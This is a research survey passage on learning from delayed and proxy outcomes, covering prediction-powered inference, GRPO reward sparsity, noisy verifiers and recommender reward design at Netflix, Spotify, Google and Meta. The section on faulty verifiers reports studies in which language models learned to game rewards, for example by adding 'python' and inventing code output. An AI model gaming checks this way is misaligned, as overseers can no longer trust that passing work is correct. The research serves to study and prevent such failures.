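Low statistical power also makes it hard to check a proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants noted that companies' tests of a surrogate index against long-term results often have little power to detect when the index's assumptions fail. A proxy can therefore pass such a test and still be unsafe to use.

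### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

An engineer with few outcomes usually has many early signals and can use them to predict the missing outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such predictions without assuming they are accurate.

Suppose a model f predicts the outcome for N cases, and the engineer knows the real outcome Y for n others. The average prediction over the N cases is precise but may be biased. The bias is the average of f − Y, which the engineer can estimate from the n cases and subtract:

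estimate = average of f over the N cases − average of (f − Y) over the n cases.

The expected value is E[f] − (E[f] − E[Y]) = E[Y], so the estimate is right on average however poor the predictions are. The two averages come from separate cases, so their variances add up:

standard error = √( var(f − Y) / n + var(f) / N ).

With outcomes alone, the standard error would be √(var(Y) / n). If N is much larger than n, adding the predictions lowers the standard error when their errors vary less than the outcomes do.

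Suppose 5% of an advertiser's leads buy, and the advertiser has predictions for 200,000 leads and known outcomes for 2,000 others. The model predicts an average of 6.2%, but it overpredicts by 1.2 points among the leads with known outcomes, so the corrected estimate is 5.0%. The variance of the outcome is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which gives a standard error of 0.0049 with outcomes alone. If the variance of the prediction error, f − Y, is 0.03, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.0039. Without the predictions, the advertiser would need 0.0475 / 0.03 ≈ 1.6 times as many outcomes, or about 3,200, for the same precision.

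The gain depends on how well the model predicts individual outcomes. In the example, the model explains 37% of their variation, which is a lot for a rare event. If it explained 5%, using the predictions would help only as much as collecting 5% more outcomes.

Poor predictions can even make the estimate less precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement called PPI++ that multiplies the predictions by a factor between zero and one, chosen to minimize the variance. When the factor is zero, the method uses only the outcomes. With large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than using outcomes alone, but with small samples it can be. For normally distributed data, it improves precision only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of outcomes. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 outcomes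 and 0.02 with 2,000.

A single correction for all leads can't change which keyword looks best, just as recalibrating form fills can't. Comparing keywords A and B therefore requires estimating the model's error separately for each keyword, using only that keyword's few sales.

In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) tested the approach on A/B tests with delayed outcomes. People usually join a test over several weeks, so outcomes are available first for those who joined earliest. If a retailer enrols customers over four weeks and counts purchases within two weeks, then after 2.8 weeks it knows the outcomes of two sevenths of the customers enrolled so far. The retailer can use these outcomes to correct predictions for the rest, while a surrogate index would use the predictions uncorrected.

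In an email experiment with 64,000 customers, Chen hid some of the outcomes at random and compared the methods. The surrogate index had a bias of 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A test for disagreement between the surrogate index and PPI++ raised a warning in only 11% of the trials, because the few remaining outcomes were too noisy to show the bias. PPI++ is safer but gains less precision, and it too needs enough outcomes. In a sample of 30,000 users from Criteo's advertising data, where conversions were rare, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true effect 85.0% of the time.

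### Which outcomes get recorded

Prediction-powered inference works only if the cases with outcomes are representative of the rest. Suppose 5% of leads buy, but salespeople record the result for 90% of the buyers and only 45% of the others, because they leave many lost deals open. Among the leads with a recorded result,

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.45) = 9.5%

bought something. Collecting more records in the same way makes the confidence interval narrower, but it stays centred on 9.5%. Adding the predictions from the example above would give 7.9%. This is closer to 5%, because the predictions reveal part of the difference between the two kinds of lead, but it is still far too high. Song and colleagues find the same in housing data: when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the unobserved outcome itself, every method they test is biased, including the one that uses only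 real outcomes.

The advertiser can correct for uneven recording if whether a result gets recorded depends only on known characteristics of the lead. If salespeople followed up half of the leads from large companies and a tenth of those from small ones, chosen at random within each group, each recorded result from a large company should count twice and each from a small one ten times. But *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics* (2024) explains that this correction requires measurements of everything that affects both the outcome and whether someone records it. A safer design is to pick a random sample of leads and follow each one until the result is known. This is harder with surveys because people can decline to answer, a problem Meta faces when it asks users about their satisfaction.

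The correction also needs some outcomes from every group that matters. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes a clothing-image classifier that must also handle images rotated by 20 degrees. Labelling more upright images never brings the uncertainty about its errors within the target, but labelling some upright and some rotated images does. Similarly, an advertiser that has never bid on a keyword can't learn that keyword's conversion rate from more sales on other keywords.

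Sometimes an action affects which people have an outcome to measure. Suppose a shop has 100 buyers who spend $100 each, and an ad brings in 50 more who spend $40 each. Average order value falls from $100 to $80, although revenue rises from $10,000 to $12,000. Comparing only buyers makes a profitable ad look harmful. Chen recommends an outcome that every person in the experiment has, such as revenue per user, with zero for people who buy nothing. Missing sales can also mislead a shop. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) note in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* that when a shop's shelves are empty, its sales log leaves out the customers who wanted to buy.

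### Groups in which every attempt fails

A model that predicts conversions learns from each failure, because a click without a sale lowers its estimate. But a language model trained with popular methods can learn nothing from a batch that contains only failures.

One of these methods is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then calculates each attempt's advantage,

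A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group,

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. The model also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds, so for a success rate p and G attempts, the share of groups without a signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

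| Success rate | No signal with 8 attempts | No signal with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 0.1% |

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that generating these groups still uses the full amount of compute. Dynamic sampling, a common remedy, discards them and generates more until there are enough useful groups. At a success rate of 1%, this takes an average of 13 groups, or 104 attempts, for each useful one. Developers can also choose easier problems, but *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that this only moves the effort to problems the model can already solve sometimes. If the success rate is exactly zero, more attempts will not produce a useful group.

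*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models did worse at points in training where more of their problems had no successful attempts, with a correlation of −0.86. The correlation doesn't show how much harm the missing signal does, because a weaker model also fails more often.

Developers can make success more likely by giving the model part of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a set of hard problems of which ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Many of the rest became learnable when the model was given the beginning of a reference solution and continued from there. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) instead extracts lessons from the failures. In one group of eight attempts, five ran out of space before making a working call to the code interpreter, and three used a flawed algorithm. Under GRPO, all eight would be treated alike and the model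 would learn nothing from them. Self-retrospection distillation gives a description of the mistakes to a teacher version of the model, which then guides the training. The first method needs a known solution and the second needs attempts whose mistakes are visible, but an unsigned contract may provide neither.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Verifiers can also give the wrong reward. Tests for a program may miss a bug, and an answer key may contain an error. The effect on training depends on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

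Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random mistakes. If a verifier accepts a share TPR of correct answers and a share FPR of wrong ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = TPR − FPR.

For example, a verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. In their model of GRPO, if J is positive, the verifier's mistakes slow learning but don't change where it ends. If J is zero, the trained model doesn't improve, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The researchers found the same boundary when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and added random errors to the rewards. Even when J is positive, the final result is the same only if training runs long enough, so with a fixed training budget, noise can still leave the model worse than it would have been without noise.

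False positives matter more when success is rare. If 1% of answers are correct and the verifier accepts all the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts produce 100 rewards for correct answers and 495 for wrong ones. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is still 0.95, so random mistakes should average out. But if the 495 accepted wrong answers share a feature, training will make that feature more likely.

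Early experiments suggested that language models can improve even when many of their training answers are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results on mathematics after training with randomly altered answers for 60% of the problems. When 90% of the answers were altered, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer. Other researchers reported large gains even when all the answers were supposedly wrong.

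Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of those datasets of supposedly wrong answers and found that about 16% were correct. They removed the correct answers and trained a mathematics model on the rest. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong answers had come from the same base model, so the model could easily produce them again and earn a reward. Using random numbers as answers did more damage and left the model worse than before training.

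Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms that might reduce the harm. With half of the answers wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers, including one that was given the true error rates. Such corrections assume that mistakes are independent, but a wrong answer key penalizes the right answer every time the model gives it. J can't be positive for that problem, even if the average J across the dataset is positive.

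Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples that each pair a question with a database query. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals.

How much error a model tolerates also depends on what it learned earlier. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of wrong answers used to train two families of models. Qwen models tolerated wrong answers well in mathematics and science, where they had already trained heavily, but got worse on graph problems once half of the answers were wrong. Llama models also got worse in mathematics at that level. Llama's training rewards hardly changed as the share of wrong answers rose, which suggests that it was memorizing them. The experiments used only problems that the model solved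 between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the results don't cover problems where noise and rare success occur together.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the effect of patterns in a verifier's mistakes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and chose the kind of mistakes the verifier made. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

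| Verifier's mistake | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

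When a format was wrongly rejected, the models learned to use another one, so there was little lasting harm. Wrongly accepting a word was worse because the models learned to use that word every time. They kept some of their skill when the word was "Certainly", because it usually came before sound reasoning, but when it was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. When the verifier accepted close answers only on one side of the correct number, it made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse. A model changes its answers during training, so a rare mistake can become common once it earns a reward.

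Egashira and colleagues then replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps restored most of the lost accuracy where learning had stopped too early. Where accuracy had collapsed, this only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse took a perfect check every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit but combined it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and the models could learn only from the perfect one. Occasional accurate outcomes can therefore correct a biased proxy, but in this experiment they arrived immediately and without error, on a simple arithmetic task.

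## How have recommender systems been trained on long-term satisfaction?

Companies rarely train a recommender system directly on retention, meaning whether people keep using or paying for the service. Netflix, Spotify and Google instead reward behaviour that they can connect to a single recommendation, such as finishing a series or returning to a podcast. Google and Meta also survey people about what they thought of an item. In the published tests, people returned to recommended items much more often, but the effects on use of the whole service were much smaller. The tests whose length is known ran for about two months or less.

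### Why retention makes a poor reward

A subscriber may see thousands of recommendations in a month but decides only once whether to renew. If she stays, the system has to divide credit for that one decision among all of them. Most subscribers would have stayed anyway, and some leave because they have lost a job or moved abroad. By the earlier sample-size calculation, a streaming service could need billions of people to detect one recommendation's effect on renewals. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls optimizing for retention alone impractical, although retention remains the company's main goal.

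Services without subscriptions have the same difficulty. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of two million people who rarely visited one of Google's platforms, only 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. In a 10-month sample, the median time to become a frequent visitor was 14 weeks. Some people took less than a month, while others' visits rose and fell over a much longer period.

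Deciding which recommendation to credit is also hard. If someone finds a podcast through search, sees it again on the home screen a week later and then listens every morning, the first recommendation may have been valuable only because the second followed it. Maystre and colleagues describe a further, organizational problem at Spotify, where separate teams run search, the home screen and the playlists, and each optimizes its own immediate results. Training on total listening would require them all to work together.

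### Predicting missing feedback at Netflix

Netflix trains its recommender on a proxy reward that depends on what a member does with a recommended title. In a simple example from Pan and colleagues, the reward combines whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up:

r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb).

The simplest choice of f is 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. This is a strong baseline, but optimizing it too hard promotes clickbait. Including completion and ratings helps because people tend to start a clickbait title and then give up on it.

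Netflix calls the process of improving the reward function f "reward engineering". The team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour reflects satisfaction, writes it into the reward, trains a new policy on past data and runs an A/B test. The reward can use information that arrives weeks after the recommendation, because the system needs the reward only for training. *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction* (Joshi, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) reports that Netflix decides which hypotheses to test first using causal analysis of past behaviour and joint analysis of earlier A/B tests. Simple correlations can mislead because, for example, members can finish only the titles they notice, and the recommender influences which titles they notice.

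A Netflix member may watch ten minutes of a series tonight and take several weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited for that later feedback before updating its recommendation policy, the policy would become out of date and would be especially bad at recommending new titles. Netflix therefore predicts the feedback that has not arrived and calculates the reward from both observed and predicted feedback.

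Suppose the reward is 0.2 for playing a series, plus 1 for finishing it, plus 1 for a thumbs-up. After the first ten minutes, a model might predict a 30% chance that the member will finish and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up. The expected reward is

0.2 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.6.

A week later, the member has watched five of the eight episodes, and the predictions rise to 80% and 30%. The reward is now 1.3. The policy can learn from the first reward estimate straight away, and later updates can use the better one. Many members finish a series without rating it, so the model also has to estimate what they thought.

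Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a reward built this way still depends only on early behaviour, but argue that it is easier to reason about. An engineer can decide how much a thumbs-up should count, but would struggle to say what ten minutes of viewing followed by a two-day break is worth. The surrogate index uses early behaviour to predict the long-term outcome itself, whereas Netflix predicts intermediate behaviour such as completion, and the team still has to choose the weights and test them.

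Netflix also found that a better network design or richer inputs often raise a model's accuracy on stored data without improving long-term satisfaction in the A/B test, and sometimes even reduce it. Pan and colleagues explain that this usually happens when the proxy reward does not fully match long-term satisfaction. For example, if the reward counts completions and short titles are easier to finish, a better model would learn this pattern, which a crude model might miss, and recommend more short titles whether or not members liked them more. This is another case of Goodhart's law, because a more capable model optimizes the proxy harder.

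The remedy is to adjust the reward to suit the better model and run another A/B test. Pan and colleagues write that their approach has been effective but do not publish the size of the gains.

### Returning listeners at Spotify

Spotify used to recommend the podcast that a listener was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues found that these were often not the podcasts that people kept listening to. They kept the existing prediction and multiplied it by a second one:

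score = P(first listen | recommendation) × (1 + expected return days).

Return days are the days a listener comes back to the show in the roughly two months after first hearing it. The 1 counts the first day, so the score is the expected number of days with the show per recommendation. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying show A and would then return on 2 days, and a 6% chance of trying show B and would then return on 9 days. The scores are 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, so the new system would recommend B, while the old one would recommend A.

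The score is a special case of a formula for the incremental effect of a recommendation:

value = [P(listen | recommended) − P(listen | not recommended)] × [1 + V(listen) − V(no listen)],

where V is the expected number of later days with the show. If the listener has never heard the show, both subtracted terms are close to zero. To check this, Spotify chose shows for a group of users and then did not display the recommendations. People in this group were about ten times less likely to start listening to the chosen show than people who saw the recommendation.

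The subtraction matters more for shows someone already follows, because a regular listener would probably return without a reminder. Analysis of past data suggests that reminders often have the largest effect on people who have listened only a little. Maystre and colleagues did not test this in the live app.

To predict return days, the researchers fit a separate linear regression for each show, using numbers that describe a listener's tastes as inputs. They trained it on people who had discovered the show anywhere in the app more than 60 days earlier. This provides far more data than a single banner could, but it assumes that people who find a show through a banner return as often as those who search for it. The predictions closely matched behaviour in the first live test, which supports the assumption. In offline experiments, focusing on individual shows reduced the data needed by a factor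 of up to 120,000 compared with a generic reinforcement learning method.

The first live test used a banner on the home screen in 12 markets. Editors chose between 3 and 74 Spotify shows for each market, and each user received one recommendation during the test week. The researchers then followed listening for 60 days. All the methods they compared would have picked the same show for 37% of users, so the results cover the other 63%. Among them, the new score produced 81% more minutes and 32% more active days with the recommended show than the old score did, although fewer people tried the show. The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few very heavy listeners can't explain the result.

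These figures count only listening to the recommended show, some of which may have replaced listening to other podcasts. A second test measured podcast listening across the whole app. For nine weeks, Spotify used the new score to rank a row of unfamiliar shows on the home screen, drawn from tens of thousands of eligible podcasts. In the eighth week, people with the new ranking spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts overall. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered shows rose by 6.2%, and 5.4% more users found a show that they played on at least three days for a total of two hours or more.

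The 1.7% is a better measure of the effect on people's overall listening than the 81%, and it is still substantial for a change to one row of one screen. The benefits took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test could have badly underestimated them. Both tests measured engagement, so they do not show whether more people kept their subscriptions or thought their time was better spent.

### Learning about a show before day 60

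Spotify's return model can't estimate the value of a newly released show, because it needs data from listeners who discovered the show at least 60 days ago. The system therefore gave every new show the same default value. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang et al.) replaces this default with an estimate that changes as listeners return or stay away.

The method starts with past shows. For each listener, Spotify has a record Y of 60 ones and zeros, with a 1 for each day that the person played the show. Averaging the records of all its listeners gives a show's engagement curve, θ. The model assumes that

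θ ~ N(μ, Σ) and Y | θ ~ N(θ, V).

Here μ is the typical curve, Σ describes how shows differ from it, and V describes how listeners differ from the curve of the show they are hearing. The normal distribution only approximates data made of ones and zeros, but it makes the calculations fast. Estimates of μ, Σ and V from past shows provide a prior for any new show.

A Bayesian filter then updates this belief every day. If a listener discovered the show four days ago, the filter uses the days observed so far and treats the rest as missing. Because Σ links early days to late ones, an unusually high return rate in the first week also raises the estimate for day 50. Summing the estimated curve over 60 days gives the expected number of active days and its remaining uncertainty.

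A simplified example uses only the first 10 days. Suppose past shows averaged 2 active days per listener in the first 10 days and 4 in the first 60. Across shows, these averages had standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and a correlation of 0.8. A new show's listeners average 2.6 active days in their first 10, with a standard deviation of 2 between listeners.

| Listeners observed for 10 days | Expected active days over 60 days | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
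|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 1.2 |

With 10 listeners, the filter attributes much of the high return rate to chance. With 100, it gives the data more weight. Adding listeners can't reduce the standard deviation below 1.2, because some shows start well and then lose their audience, which only becomes clear over time.

The full algorithm also uses Thompson sampling to decide which shows to try. For each user, it draws one plausible curve for every show from the current probability distribution and recommends the show whose curve has the highest total. A show with an uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps collecting data on it. As the estimates become more precise, the algorithm stops recommending weak shows.

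To measure how much the early data helps, Zhang and colleagues define the value of progressive feedback. In their normal model, it is

VoPF = ½ × ln(variance with complete records only / variance with partial records too),

where the variance is the remaining uncertainty about a show's average 60-day result. In the example with 100 listeners, nobody has a complete record yet, so VoPF is ½ × ln(2.0² / 1.34²) = 0.40. The researchers prove that partial records multiply the main term in their upper bound on the average loss per recommendation by exp(−VoPF), which is 0.67 here. If early behaviour says nothing about later behaviour, VoPF is zero and the bound is the same as for a system that waits. If early behaviour predicts the result perfectly, the system learns as if there were no delay.

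VoPF is defined as if every past user had tried the show in question, so it depends on the data and not on the algorithm. A company can therefore estimate it from old records and compare several early signals before building anything.

A simulation using 8.77 million Spotify listening records compared the method with a system that waited 60 days for the full result, a system that learned only from whether people returned the next day, and an ideal system that saw the full result immediately. The new method did almost as well as the ideal system, while the next-day system kept making serious mistakes however long it ran. When one of the 60 available shows was new each day, waiting was no better than using the next-day proxy, and the new method lost less than half as much as either.

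This result depended on data from past shows. When the researchers replaced the starting belief fitted to that data with an uninformative one, the method did about as badly as waiting. This is a risk for a new kind of show, since its listeners may not behave like those of earlier shows.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users on a row of unfamiliar podcasts. The control group used the existing 60-day model, and the treatment group used the version that also learned from partial records. The number of recommendations people saw stayed almost the same.

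| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | More than +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | More than +50% | More than +10% |

The new model moved recommendations away from recent shows that later proved weak and towards those that kept their listeners. In the test, Spotify ranked shows by their expected value, without Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration, so the gains are evidence only for the daily updates. The measurements include only listening that began with a click on this row, so part of the increase could have come at the expense of other listening, as in the banner test.

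### Rewarding patterns of behaviour at YouTube

Google has published two ways of changing a recommender's reward on a platform it describes only as one of the largest, with billions of users. Both build on a recommender that Maystre and colleagues associate with YouTube. This recommender learns through the REINFORCE algorithm, which makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, so engineers can change what the system learns by multiplying some of the rewards.

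Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour in rare visitors' first four weeks that predicted whether they would become frequent visitors five months later. They considered the variety of topics people watched, repeat viewing, how much of each item people finished and how soon they came back to particular pages. A random forest using these patterns ranked a future frequent visitor above another user 69% of the time. This fell to between 57% and 63% among people who had watched similar amounts, so part of the prediction had come from how active people were.

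Two patterns predicted well in most groups: the variety of topics and the time between visits to the home page. The researchers measured variety by entropy,

D = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of a person's viewing in topic i over two weeks. If the person watched a recommended item, the system multiplied its original reward by

exp[5 × (D after watching − D before watching)].

For example, if someone has watched eight cooking videos and two music videos, a first travel video raises D from 0.50 to 0.76 and multiplies the reward by about 3.7. Another cooking video lowers D slightly and multiplies the reward by 0.88. The reward is zero for any video the person ignores, so the system gains nothing by offering variety that people don't want.

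The choice of diversity measure matters. People who became frequent visitors watched more topics, but their viewing became more concentrated on a few favourites. Entropy, one measure of diversity, rose over time, but another measure fell because it compares a person's viewing with an even split across topics. Rewarding the second measure would have pushed people away from the viewing pattern associated with more frequent visits.

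For the home page, the system multiplied the reward by 11 if the person returned there within a set time and watched something long enough to count as high-quality viewing. This rewards a quick return after each recommendation, although the eventual goal is a habit that takes months to develop.

The logs can't show that either pattern causes people to visit more. Wang and colleagues argue that a pattern is more likely to be causal if it predicts well in many groups of users. But in the advertising example, form fills predict sales among the people who clicked each keyword, and ranking the keywords by form fills still gives the wrong order. The live experiments are better evidence. Rewarding variety significantly improved a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting frequency, and the effect grew during the experiment. Rewarding returns to the home page made people visit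 more often, mainly those who had rarely visited before. This increase is partly built in, because every return to the home page is also a visit.

### Filling in missing survey answers

Even long-term behaviour can be misleading, since people may keep watching things they later regret. A survey asks them directly how satisfied they are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the answers as sparse but high-quality, and treats them as a direct reflection of true satisfaction. However, a question that appears right after a video measures a first impression, so the answer is another fast proxy, although its errors may differ from those of clicks.

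*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes more than two million survey answers about items that people had recently viewed. People who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but those who finished the same share often rated it very differently, so surveys can add information that completion rates miss. For example, a person might watch a misleading video to the end and then give it one star.

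Only about 2% of people answered the survey, and Google asked about few items, so the system had roughly one rating for every few thousand interactions. A bonus added only where a rating existed would hardly have changed the policy, so the researchers trained the recommender's network to also predict the rating each person would have given each item. The reward then combined the predicted rating with the usual engagement signals. Recommending and predicting ratings used the same descriptions of users and items, so the rating predictions could use patterns learned from the much larger set of viewing data.

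In a live test, the recommender suggested more items with high satisfaction and fewer with low satisfaction. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although neither was part of the training target. This makes it less likely that the system had only learned to exploit errors in its own rating predictions.

By 2019, YouTube had documented a model that predicts survey answers for use in ranking, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The review also reports that several platforms found such models worked better for some types of content than for others. If a model overrates one type, the ranking will favour that type for all users, including those who never answered a survey.

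### Meta's survey layer for Reels

Meta added a model that predicts survey answers, called User True Interest Survey (UTIS), to Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, Meta randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks people to answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta reports that it collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for uneven sampling and for people who don't respond.

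The weights matter if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose half of viewers use Reels heavily and half use it lightly, and 4% of the heavy users and 1% of the light users answer the survey. If 70% of videos match the interests of heavy users and 40% match those of light users, the true average is 55%. But heavy users supply four fifths of the answers, so the raw survey average is 64%. Counting each light user's answer four times corrects it to 55%. As with the sales records, the weights can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as irritated viewers being less willing to answer.

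Thousands of answers a day are too few to train a large recommender from scratch. Meta instead trains a small model that uses its main model's predictions of how people will respond to each video. The small model takes these predictions and some information about the user and the video as inputs, and estimates the chance that the user would say the video matches their interests. To simplify training, Meta converts the five possible answers to yes or no.

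Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to infer people's interests.

| | Earlier rules | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Because more than a third of the model's predicted matches are still wrong, Meta uses the prediction as one of several inputs to the final ranking. A high prediction gives the video a modest boost, and a low one moves it down. The system also uses the predictions earlier to help find candidate videos.

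In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. These results show that the model works on new recommendations, but the ratings are the same kind of survey answer that Meta trained it to predict. Total engagement, a separate measure but still a short-term one, rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that retention improved but gives no figure.

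### Asking people whether they will return

In another survey at Meta, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked people after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts. The study collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two other questions: whether a video matched people's interests and whether it had been worth their time. The survey could appear after any video, including one the person had skipped. The study weighted the answers so that people who responded resembled those who did not in age, region and activity.

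A model that used only behaviour and background information predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would return the next day. Adding people's answers to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83%. For people with little viewing history, it rose from 73% to 76%. The other two questions did not significantly improve the prediction.

This is strong evidence that the answer predicts who will come back, but weaker evidence that the video caused them to. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" after almost any video. The model accounts for the previous 28 days of activity, which removes some of this effect, but their answer may also reflect plans that the activity record doesn't show.

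To use the survey in ranking, the researchers trained a logistic regression to estimate p, the probability of a positive answer for any person and video. It adjusts the existing score as follows:

| Predicted probability | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| p above 0.76 | Add a fixed bonus α |
| p between 0.38 and 0.76 | No change |
| p below 0.38 | Subtract β × (0.38 − p) |

The middle range prevents uncertain predictions from changing the ranking. About 80% of the positive predictions were correct at the upper threshold, and about 60% of the negative predictions were correct at the lower one.

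In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (95% confidence interval: 0.004% to 0.056%). Reports of content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

One reason for the small effect on visits may be that the live system predicts people's answers, partly from predictions of their behaviour, instead of using real ones. The rise from 78% to 83% came from asking people. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the answers had little in common with any single engagement signal, which makes them useful as new information but hard to predict from the signals the system already has. The researchers caution that next-day returns and a two-week test do not establish long-term value for users.

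### Retention, engagement and satisfaction

The companies use similar words for different measurements, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Method | Main result of the live test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, reward engineering | No figures published | Long-term satisfaction, by Netflix's own metrics |
| Spotify, 60-day score | 1.7% more podcast listening in week 8 | Engagement across the app |
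| Spotify, daily updates | 7% more active days per recommendation seen | Engagement with recommended shows |
| Google, variety and home-page visits | More frequent visits | Return visits |
| Google, predicted ratings | More items with high satisfaction | Survey scores |
| Meta, UTIS | 5.4% more high ratings | Survey scores |
| Meta, Retentive Relevance | 0.030% more sessions per user | Return visits over 14 days |

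No test in the table gives a figure for how many people cancelled a subscription or stopped using the service. A return visit is closer to retention than a click is, but people can return out of habit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, and suggests that platforms could ask people about these preferences directly. By that definition, more listening is a good result only if the listeners would have chosen it on reflection, and Spotify did not ask them in its tests.

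All of these results come from the companies, which choose what to publish. If a company tests 40 changes that do nothing, it can expect about one to show a statistically significant improvement by chance. A result whose confidence interval starts just above zero, like the one for sessions per user at Meta, therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The gains from Spotify's daily updates are much larger. Zhang and colleagues report that further tests in other parts of the app increased confidence in those gains before Spotify introduced the method for all users.

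## How are language models trained on outcomes that arrive later?

Developers have trained language models on real outcomes mainly when the wait is short or already over. They use past events with known results, events that resolve the next day, or users' reactions within the hour. When an outcome would take longer, they predict or simulate it.

### Immediate rewards and late ones

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's result, for example by running its code against tests or comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. The check takes seconds or minutes, so developers can generate as many attempts as their computing budget allows and update the model right away. Training in these fields is difficult because credit is sparse. The model gets one score for thousands of words of reasoning, and it may learn nothing from a group of attempts that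 all fail.

Sales, elections and a customer's later regret take time to happen, and more computing power can't shorten the wait. Each outcome also happens only once. A model can attempt a math problem a thousand times and have each attempt graded separately, but a thousand forecasts of one election are all graded against the same result, which is partly luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite good support, which is one reason some developers grade the research behind a forecast instead of its accuracy.

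### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting has become the main test case for training on late outcomes, because prediction markets such as Polymarket supply thousands of dated questions with public answers. The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score,

reward = −(p − y)²,

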